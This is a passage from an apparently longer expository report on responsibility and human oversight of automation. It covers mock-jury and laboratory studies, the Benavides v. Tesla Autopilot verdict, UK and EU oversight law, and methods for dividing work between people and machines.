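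Penn State reports that the team used the brain bleed case again in a 2026 follow-up, this time varying the radiologist's routine. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that in a mock trial with nearly 300 jurors, 75% found fault with a radiologist who had read the scan once, and 53% with one who had read it twice. The second reading had not found the bleed, so the jurors were giving credit for effort. Requiring two readings might protect a hospital's radiologists in court, but it would use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

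Treatment decisions are more complicated because the AI may recommend something other than standard care. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) gave participants a case in which a woman with ovarian cancer got worse after chemotherapy. Her doctor had given either the standard dose or a different one, and the AI had recommended either the dose she received or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The study included 248 German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts usually leave the decision to a jury.

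The averages below are grouped by the dose the doctor gave, which makes the effect of the AI's advice easier to see. (The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

| Dose given | AI's advice | American adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
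| Non-standard | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Other dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Participants rated the doctor's decision as more reasonable when the AI agreed with it, whichever dose the doctor gave. Among the American adults, the AI's agreement raised ratings by 0.42 points for either dose. Some of the differences among the German participants were too small to be significant. Every average was above the midpoint of 4, so participants generally thought that a careful doctor could have made any of these decisions.

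Tacconelli and colleagues found that accepting and rejecting the AI's advice were statistically equivalent when it recommended a non-standard dose. They designed their test to rule out only medium or larger differences, so there may still be a small one.

People in these studies answered alone after reading a short description, without hearing lawyers or expert witnesses, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts. Still, a doctor who read them would conclude that agreeing with the machine is safer, which is one of the dangers Woods saw in the double bind.

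### Measuring a person's causal share

It is easier to judge whether blame is fair with some idea of how much the person affected the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to calculate this. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If each possible outcome has a probability *p*, the entropy in bits is:

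H = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The person's share of causal responsibility is:

share = uncertainty in the outcome once the machine's output is known ÷ total uncertainty in the outcome

Suppose a machine tells a factory inspector to accept half of all items and reject the other half, in no predictable order. The inspector follows each kind of advice 90% of the time, and so also accepts half of the items overall. The total uncertainty is therefore 1 bit. Anyone who knows the machine's advice can predict the inspector's decision with 90% confidence, which leaves an uncertainty of:

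−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

The inspector's share is 0.47 ÷ 1, or 0.47. Other rates of agreement give different shares.

| How often the inspector follows the machine | Inspector's share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

An inspector who overrules one in ten of the machine's recommendations still has nearly half of the causal responsibility, but an inspector who always follows them has none, because the machine's output determines every decision.

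In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students sort items into good and defective ones with a machine's help. The items were rectangles, and defective ones tended to be longer. Douer and Meyer made students weak or strong inspectors by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. The machine was also either weak, classifying 69% of items correctly, or strong, classifying 87% correctly. They compared each student's actual share of responsibility with the share that would have earned the best score.

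| Inspector | Machine | Best share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The weak inspectors interfered far too much with the strong machine. They would have done better to follow it every time, so they took on a larger share of the responsibility by making the results worse.

The best share also depends on how designers set the machine. In a second experiment, Douer and Meyer used an equally sensitive machine that was tuned to catch 99.6% of defects, but it also flagged 65% of the good items. According to their model, a weak inspector's best share rises from 12% to 73% with this machine, because someone has to decide which of the many alarms to ignore.

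The students judged their own contribution fairly accurately. On a scale from 1 to 7, the weak inspectors rated it 2.5 with the strong machine and 4.3 with the weak one. Douer and Meyer also asked whether a human who used the system would remain responsible for the classification process. With the strong machine, the weak inspectors' average answer was 4.3, well above their 2.5 for contribution, though the questions were worded differently and the two numbers are not strictly comparable. The students may have felt that a person can contribute little and still be answerable for the result.

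People who only watch may find it harder to see how much the machine matters. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) gave 30 pairs of students the same kind of task, with one student working and the other watching. The workers rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the weak machine and 2.5 with the strong one. The observers rated the workers' contribution at 4.2 and 3.1, a smaller difference. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may hold workers responsible for bad outcomes even when the workers were right to trust the machine.

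A study of a dairy's control room found that, for a common type of fault, the automation was so much better than the operator that the operator did best by always following it. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* therefore puts the operator's causal responsibility at zero. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) reports that the operator also rated it low, but most other people at the dairy disagreed.

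The managers were not necessarily wrong, because they may have been thinking about the operator's duties, which the measure leaves out. An operator who checks every recommendation carefully and agrees with all of them gets the same zero as one who never looks, while an inspector who ignores the machine and decides by tossing a coin gets a full share. The measure also does not account for what a person knew, or for who designed the machine and chose to use it.

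Douer and Meyer's measure of human responsibility averages over all outcomes, regardless of how much harm each would do. In the factory example, an inspector who overruled the machine once in 10,000 items would have a share of about 0.0015, even if that one decision prevented a disaster. The measure also assumes that the person and the machine behave consistently over time, but supervisors matter most when a machine suddenly fails in a new way. The measure is most useful as a warning. If the operators' share is close to zero in the cases that cause harm, the company should not rely on them as a safeguard or blame them as though they had been one.

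### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury had to quantify responsibility for a real crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

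Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had allowed drivers to use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, outside what Feigh and Pritchett would call its boundary conditions. In August 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

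As in the experiments, the jury blamed the driver more than the company but still held the company partly at fault. The damages nonetheless fell more heavily on Tesla because they included punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee was also a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because he could have avoided the crash by watching the road, as the system required. The case for holding Tesla partly responsible is that a manufacturer can foresee that some drivers will look away and can design the car accordingly.

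Tesla's appeal could still overturn the verdict or reduce the damages. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites the website Electrek, describes a brief that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed on 9 July 2026. They asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply a limit in Florida law. With Tesla's $43 million in compensatory damages, the limit would cap punitive damages at $129 million. This would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $172 million without changing the jury's division of fault.

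A lawsuit like this one settles responsibility years after the event, and only for the people involved. Lawmakers can settle it in advance, so drivers and companies know what they will be held responsible for.

### Moving responsibility or keeping an overseer

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is not responsible for the driving while the car drives itself. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene. A company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, is then responsible for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and cannot be guilty of an offence, such as speeding, that arises from how the car drives itself. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and must be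 fit to drive in case the car signals them to take over.

A request to take over must give the user-in-charge enough time to respond. If they do nothing, the car must be able to deal with the situation safely, though they regain a driver's legal responsibilities when the time runs out. This largely meets Flemisch's condition that responsibility should not exceed ability. It also guards against the tendency to blame drivers that *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found, because a court does not have to rely on its own sense of how much a driver could have done.

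However, under the Act, a car that needs somebody to watch the road is not self-driving, and the person watching is still legally the driver. The Act would not have helped McGee or the operator in Tempe. People who supervise a machine that does most of the driving keep the responsibility, even though they are the most exposed to a double bind. A manufacturer can also avoid taking on responsibility by never applying for authorisation and telling drivers to stay alert, although the Act does make it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. The government has been aiming to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

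The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

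"Authority" here means the power to override, but the other requirements come closer to making that power usable. They cover much of what Feigh and Pritchett say a responsible person needs. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of cases per overseer, so an employer could appoint a well-trained person and still give them an impossible workload. The duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

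The two laws suit different kinds of work. A car can come to a safe stop when nobody takes over, and regulators can compare its driving with a careful human driver's. It is much harder to specify in advance what counts as a correct decision about a job applicant, or to build a machine that can detect when it has misjudged an applicant. The EU's approach makes sense where a machine's limits are hard to define, provided the overseer can find its mistakes.

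### Green's criticism of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used in government. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice, and struggle to tell one from the other.

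He also argued that the policies do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, it can blame that official instead of the people who chose the algorithm. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here the policy itself puts the person in that position.

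Green wanted agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for a decision at all, and to produce evidence that any human oversight they rely on works. Agencies would have to let the public review this case before using the algorithm. He did not propose handing the decisions over to machines.

The experiments give him some support. Douer and Meyer's weak inspectors made a strong machine's results worse, and the mock jurors' verdicts would give a nervous doctor a reason to go along with the machine. But the inspectors were students judging rectangles, and the machine never failed in a new way. The inspectors' results are weaker evidence about an experienced official who knows things about a case that are not in the data.

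There is also a good case for keeping oversight rules even if overseers miss most errors. An applicant whom a system has wrongly rejected needs someone who can listen to an explanation and change the decision. Someone also has to be able to switch off a failing system. If lawmakers repealed the rules without replacing them, organisations could drop overseers to save money and put no other safeguard in place.

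The EU's rules address part of Green's criticism by placing duties on the companies that build and use a system as well as on the person who oversees it. The rules do not require anyone to prove that the oversight works before using the system. An agency could test its oversight by adding known errors to its overseers' ordinary caseload and publish the proportion they catch.

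## Design methods that begin with whole roles

Most methods of function allocation deal with one function at a time, so they offer little help to an agency that has to redesign a job, for example, after finding that its overseers miss most of the known errors used to test them. According to *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, the most detailed guidance for nuclear plants dates from 1983. Designers following it plot each function on a chart by how well a person and a machine would perform it. They assign the function to whichever would do much better, but if the two would do about equally well, they can decide by cost or by what workers prefer. They then test the whole allocation and revise it.

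Several research groups start instead with everything one agent will have to do. Some use a computer to find functions that belong together, and others rely on designers' judgement.

### Cutting a network into roles

Bhattacharyya represents the work as a network. Each action is a node, and its weight is the number of times an agent performs it. A link joins two actions when one uses information that the other has set, and the link's weight is the number of times this happens. One run of Work Models that Compute, the Georgia Tech simulation program, supplies all the weights. The designer states who is responsible for each action and how much work each agent can take on. An optimiser then divides the actions so that as little information as possible passes between agents.

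The invented greenhouse illustrates this with three watering tasks (check the soil, decide, open the valves) and three heating tasks (check the air, choose a target, light the heater). Suppose that in each group, information passes from one task to the next three times a day, giving two links of weight 3. Soil dries faster in a hotter greenhouse, so once a day the watering decision also uses the target temperature, which adds one link of weight 1 between the groups.

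If one agent does the watering and another does the heating, only the weak link runs between them, so the combined weight of the links between agents is 1. If the decision about water moves to the heating agent, the weak link no longer runs between them, but the decision's two links to the other watering tasks do, and the combined weight rises to 3 + 3 = 6. The watering agent would have to report the state of the soil, wait for an answer and then open the valves.

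Giving all six tasks to one agent incurs no penalty, so the optimiser will do that unless a limit on taskload prevents it. If each agent must have three tasks, giving the watering tasks to one and the heating tasks to the other incurs the smallest penalty.

Responsibility complicates this because the method, like the group's simulations, adds a check whenever one agent does a task that another is responsible for. Suppose a person is responsible for the whole greenhouse, and each task or check counts as one. If the person does the watering, they have three tasks and three checks on the heating. Taking over the heating would give them six tasks, and handing over the watering would give them six checks. The total is always six, so if the person can manage only five, someone else has to become responsible for part of the greenhouse, however the tasks are divided.

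Bhattacharyya applied the method to the three aircraft landing at Schiphol, dividing 25 actions between the flight crews and the air traffic controller. There were 60 problems to solve, one for each combination of two aims, six rules about taskload and five divisions of responsibility. Bhattacharyya solved them with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly mixes and alters its best solutions so far.

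The program gave one side all the work when that side was responsible for everything, the aim was to keep the flow of information low, and there was no rule about taskload. This left no information to pass on and no mismatches, but the other side had nothing to do. The coherency percentage has the same weakness.

One rule required both sides to have the same total taskload, counting checks. If the controller is responsible for everything, the controller's actions and checks always add up to the whole operation, as in the greenhouse. The crews can match that total only by doing all the work themselves, which leaves the controller with a job that is mostly monitoring. Bhattacharyya found that this rule, although it sounds fair, gave the controller much more monitoring than the other rules did.

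The program also produced some odd roles. In one solution, one side calculated the distance to the runway for two aircraft and the other side calculated it for the third. The third aircraft needed the calculation more often, so this split helped to equalise the number of actions. A computer could easily handle the exception, but a busy controller would have to remember it. The method does not penalise irregular work, although Feigh and Pritchett stress that people depend on regularity.

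Bhattacharyya also reversed the aim and looked for divisions of work that pass as much information as possible between agents. Designers might want more exchange so that agents can check each other's work, or less if they fear that hackers will disrupt communications. The average amount of information nearly tripled. When one side was responsible for everything and there was no rule about taskload, the program assigned all the work to the other side, so every action had a mismatch between who did it and who was responsible for it. Bhattacharyya concludes that no single allocation is best, because the choice depends on the goals of the operation.

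No controllers or pilots tried any of the 60 solutions, which may be efficient on paper and still be poor jobs.

### Repairing a spacecraft

In *Computational Methodology for the Allocation of Work and Interaction in Human-Robot Teams* (2019), IJtsma, Ma and colleagues leave the choice of allocation to the designer. The designer models the work and looks for clusters of actions that share something, such as a purpose, location, set of tools or information. The designer then builds a few allocations around these clusters. A simulation adds the teamwork that each allocation requires and shows how the work unfolds.

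In their example, two astronauts and three robots inspect and repair a panel, a filter and wiring on the outside of a spacecraft. The robots cannot be accountable for what they do, so an astronaut or mission control has to monitor each one or confirm its work. In most of the simulations, an astronaut also controlled the robotic arm by hand. In one, the astronaut gave the arm a command, did something else while it worked, and then confirmed the result.

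| What the designer kept together | How the astronaut supervised the arm | Mission time |
|---|---|---|
| Each general function, such as inspection | Control by hand | 1 h 26 min |
| Each general function, such as inspection | Command and confirm | 1 h 3 min |
| Actions that use the same tools and information | Control by hand | 1 h 21 min |
| Few functions, so that agents could work in parallel | Control by hand | 1 h 11 min |

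Among the missions with manual control, the allocation that kept each general function whole took the longest, because the other agents spent a lot of time waiting for the astronaut. Splitting the functions saved 15 minutes, so a designer who cared only about speed would have chosen those scattered roles. But the team then had to exchange more information, hand over more tools and travel more between work sites.

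However, changing how the astronaut supervised the arm saved 23 minutes without changing who performed which function. It also reduced the information the team had to exchange by 13%. Much of the apparent disadvantage of coherent roles in this example therefore came from constant supervision. A designer who compared only the three allocations would have missed the fastest option.

These times are simulated, and the simulation penalises scattered roles only for the communication, handovers and travel they require. It leaves out the chance that a real astronaut would lose track of a repair split among three agents, so it may understate the value of keeping a function whole.

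### A score for how well roles fit

IJtsma and Hargis score the fit between roles and clusters with a measure from network theory called modularity. In its simplest form, it is:

modularity = share of link weight that stays inside roles − share expected by chance

The chance share is the sum of the squares of each role's share of all the link ends. If one agent waters the greenhouse and another heats it, 12 of the 13 units of link weight stay inside the roles, and each role has half of the link ends. The score is 12/13 − (0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.42.

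| Division of the greenhouse work | Information that crosses | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| One agent waters and the other heats | 1 | 0.42 |
| One agent does everything | 0 | 0 |
| One agent only opens the valves | 3 | −0.03 |
| The agent that heats also decides about water | 6 | −0.11 |

Modularity corrects one fault in the simple count of information, which gives its best score when one agent does everything. It also gives a low score to the leftover job of the person who only opens the valves, which the coherency percentage rated at 78%. Like the percentage, though, modularity would give the same score if the person and the machine swapped jobs.

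IJtsma and Hargis applied the measure to a robot that drives through debris after a disaster with help from a remote operator. The robot drives, selects its next waypoint, takes pictures and monitors its battery and temperature, while the operator points the camera. Either can plan the path, locate obstacles and work out where the robot is. The operator also has to monitor the robot, predict what it will do and redirect it. IJtsma and Hargis include this coordination in the network as separate work.

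If the two roles matched the natural clusters exactly, modularity would be 0.285. This is impossible because some functions already belong to one agent, and the best available score is 0.082. The score reaches 0.082 when the operator locates both the obstacles and the robot, or does all three shared functions. The worst score is −0.163, when the operator does only the path planning of the three shared functions and the robot does the other two.

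In that worst division, the operator would constantly need information from the robot, because path planning depends heavily on knowing where the obstacles and the robot are. A designer who compared people and machines function by function might easily choose it, reasoning that people are good at planning and machines are good at measuring. But one of the two best divisions is close to manual control, so a designer who pursued modularity alone might give up automation that works.

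IJtsma and Hargis also simulated 135 drives across a map of a nuclear plant after an earthquake. They varied how far ahead the robot and operator could plan, and how old the planned path could be before someone had to update it. When the path was too old, the robot drove into unsafe areas. When the path was updated more often than necessary, the operator and robot had to exchange more information for little benefit.

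Planning further ahead kept the path usable for longer and reduced the number of updates it needed. IJtsma and Hargis therefore suggest better sensors and planning tools, and a display that shows how long the current plan will remain valid. These changes would make the operator's role easier without reallocating any functions.

They have not tested the method with users, but they propose experiments that compare the decisions designers make with and without it. Even if the method helped designers, someone would still have to check whether operators did better with the resulting systems.

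### KOMPASS and whole jobs

The National Research Council's *Emerging Needs and Opportunities for Human Factors Research* (1995) describes how the assembly line reduced jobs to a few repetitive tasks that required little discretion or knowledge. Work psychologists who objected to such jobs argued that people should have whole tasks, in which they plan the work, do it and check the result. Grote, Ryser and colleagues (2000) applied this idea to automated production in *KOMPASS*, with a method for what they call complementary function allocation.

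*Human-Centred Collaborative System Supporting JIT Delivery in Manufacturing* (Černetič and Blatnik, 2005) explains that designers who use KOMPASS examine the work at three levels: first the whole work system, then each person's job, then how people and machines divide the functions.

| Level | Criteria | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Whole work system | 6 | The unit has a complete set of functions; workers can do one another's jobs and help each other |
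| Each person's job | 8 | The task is complete; it requires thinking and planning; the person can learn from it |
| Division between person and machine | 5 | The person can follow what the machine is doing, actively controls the process and can change the allocation |

The role of the pilot who extends the speed brakes on request would score poorly on several of these criteria, because someone or something else has planned the descent. The criteria closely match the top-down half of Feigh and Pritchett's definition of a coherent role. They also cover whether a job is worth having, which the five requirements mostly leave out.

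Černetič and Blatnik tried the method at a Slovenian factory that makes electricity meters. A computer system there coordinated the delivery of about 360 components from 35 outside suppliers and eight internal ones, and handled about 90 requests a day. Over more than a year, the evaluators studied the software, played a simple delivery game with it and visited the factory. They then interviewed the staff who developed and maintained the system.

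The evaluators rated the individual jobs very good, the division between people and machines good, and the work system fairly good. They concluded that making the division between people and machines more flexible offered the most room for improvement, although "fairly good" seems to be the lowest of the three ratings.

Their scoring also makes the results hard to interpret. They multiplied the importance of each criterion, from 0 to 2, by how well the system met it, from 1 to 5. A very important criterion that the system meets badly (2 × 1) therefore gets the same score as a less important one that it meets acceptably (1 × 2). A manager who looked only at the scores could overlook the more serious problem.

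The evaluation shows that people can use KOMPASS outside the production lines its developers designed it for. But the evaluators did not measure how fast or accurately people worked, or compare the factory before and after a redesign, so they could not tell whether the method improves anyone's work.

### Helping each other before dividing the work

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues criticize function allocation and similar approaches for relying on levels of autonomy to decide who should do what. They want designers to begin with interdependence, the ways in which people and machines need or could use each other's help.

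In an interdependence analysis, designers list the tasks and the agents, human or machine, that might perform each one. They judge whether each agent could do the task alone, could do it more reliably with help, or would need help to do it at all. They then work out what the agents would need to see, predict and redirect in each other's work. Several arrangements may work, so the team can switch who leads a task if circumstances change.

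This approach would suit the task of judging whether the speed brakes will be enough during a descent. The flight management system can calculate the aircraft's path, but controllers may have told the pilot that they expect to relax an altitude restriction. Because the pilot and the system can help each other, a designer would show the pilot the predicted path early and let the pilot enter the likely change into the system. The pilot would then have a real part in managing the descent, even though the system still controlled the path.

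There is some practical evidence for the approach. In 2014, Matthew Johnson and colleagues described using it to prepare for a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which teams operated a simulated robot in a disaster. Their team came first out of 26. This shows that the method can contribute to a very good system, but the team may also have had better programmers or better walking software.

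IJtsma and Hargis criticise interdependence analysis because it describes the work at one moment and does not represent coordination as work in itself. An agent may be able to help with every task but not with four at once. Ernst, Militello and Roth address this by combining the analysis with simulation. Their method begins with the future working environment and the thinking it will demand of people, then explores interdependencies, simulates the work and compares the options. They used it to study crews and function allocations for a new US Army reconnaissance helicopter, which the Army cancelled in 2024.

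### Delegating work by name

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman's playbook lets the person divide the work during the operation. Each "play" is a named package of work that everyone understands, as in a sports team. An operator of uncrewed aircraft might call a play for watching a road and leave the details to the software, or also specify the route and the aircraft. The person and the software need a shared model of how large tasks break down into smaller ones, so the person can delegate at either level.

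Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested a simple playbook with people in 2005, whereas other researchers have usually tested their methods on models. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They performed best when they could both call automated plays and steer robots by hand, rather than do only one, although their workload rose slightly. In another experiment, more flexible control helped people who supervised four robots but not those who supervised eight.

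This is direct evidence that people can do better when they control the allocation. It does not show that coherence caused the improvement, because the experiments varied how much choice people had, not how well their tasks fitted together. Choosing and instructing plays also adds teamwork, so the loss of the benefit with eight robots is a reason for caution.

Delegation also creates mismatches, because the operator usually remains responsible for what the robots do. But the operator knows when each mismatch begins and what the robots should achieve, which makes monitoring easier. A pilot who finds that the automation has changed mode by itself has neither advantage. An operator can still call too many plays to keep track of, so a playbook needs to limit how much one person can delegate at once.

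### Marking who decides and who answers

In *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions*, Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues (2019) propose drawing a separate task diagram for each role that a person or a computer might have. Arrows between the diagrams show when an event in one triggers a task in another, such as when a computer displays a suggestion that a person then has to read. A crown on a task means the person or computer doing it has the right to decide, and a set of scales means they are responsible for the outcome.

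They demonstrate the notation with the Game of Fifteen, in which two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9. The first player to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. In one version, the computer suggests a number, and the player can accept it or ask for another. The diagrams show that the player has to read the suggestion, remember it, compare it with the numbers already taken and decide whether to accept it. A list containing only "the computer chooses the number and the player approves it" would leave out most of this work.

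The diagrams could help a designer find mismatches, but only if they used a different idea of responsibility. Bouzekri and colleagues assign responsibility to computers as well as people, and use it to trace which agent caused an unwanted result. They analyse a system that acts unless a person vetoes the action within a time limit, and hold the computer responsible if there is no veto. A court might well blame the person who failed to stop it, so a designer who followed their analysis could remove a double bind from the diagram without removing it from the person's work.

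The notation does not require this, and a designer could instead reserve the scales for people and organisations, then look for every task that a machine performs and a person answers for. The diagrams would also show what information that person receives and when. Bouzekri and colleagues plan to use such diagrams to estimate mental workload, but they have not tested the notation with operators, and their example is a game in which losing harms nobody.

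*Toward meaningful human control of autonomous weapons systems through function allocation* (Canellas and Haga, 2015) applies Feigh and Pritchett's five requirements to the question of what meaningful human control of a weapon would involve. The requirements are useful here because a right to veto is easy to write into a procedure but gives little control to someone who has to approve a strike every few seconds.

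### What the methods achieve and cost

A designer choosing among these methods needs to know whether each one gives the person a coherent role, what it does about mismatches, and whether anyone has tested it with people.

| Method | Coherent role for the person | Mismatches | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya's network | Keeps related actions together, but may produce irregular or empty roles | Removes some by moving work, if that serves its aim | None |
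| IJtsma and colleagues' clusters and modularity | Helps the designer find or score such roles | Exposes the monitoring they require | None |
| KOMPASS | Makes whole jobs an explicit goal | May reduce them by giving people more control | Evaluators' ratings of one system |
| Interdependence analysis | Connects the person's work to the machine's, but may leave it scattered | Makes them easier to manage | A contest win, with no controlled comparison |
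| Playbook | Packages work coherently, but the person may hold too many packages | Lets the person choose when to create them | Better performance in a laboratory game |
| Bouzekri and colleagues' task models | Shows the role without improving it | Exposes them if the designer marks responsibility correctly | None |

KOMPASS addresses scattered tasks most directly, because designers consider the person's whole job before they divide functions between person and machine. The playbook has the best experimental support, but that support is more for flexible delegation than for coherent roles. The network methods are probably most useful for large systems with too many connections to trace by hand, provided that someone who knows the work reviews the resulting roles.

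To keep a role coherent, an organisation may have to give up automation that works. In the simulated descents, the more automated designs performed better in a tailwind than those in which the pilot set the altitudes. An airline that gave pilots control of the whole vertical side of the flight might therefore have pilots who understood the descent better but were busier and flew less precisely. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much better those pilots would handle a failure, which none of these methods can predict.

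Keeping the automation and involving the person more closely creates a different burden, because the two have to coordinate. A pilot who tells the flight management system about a likely clearance has one more thing to enter, possibly at a busy moment. Interdependence analysis can identify dozens of such opportunities to help, and a designer who supported all of them could easily overload the pilot. The simulations would help the designer find out which exchanges coincide with other work.

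Removing a mismatch also means moving either the work or the responsibility. Designers can return a function to the person who answers for it, but that person may do it worse than the machine. Moving responsibility to the manufacturer, as the UK has done for self-driving cars, keeps the automation, but designers can seldom do this themselves. They therefore need to discuss responsibility with their employer, and sometimes with a regulator, before they divide the work. Otherwise they may find, as in the greenhouse, that no division gives the person a manageable job.
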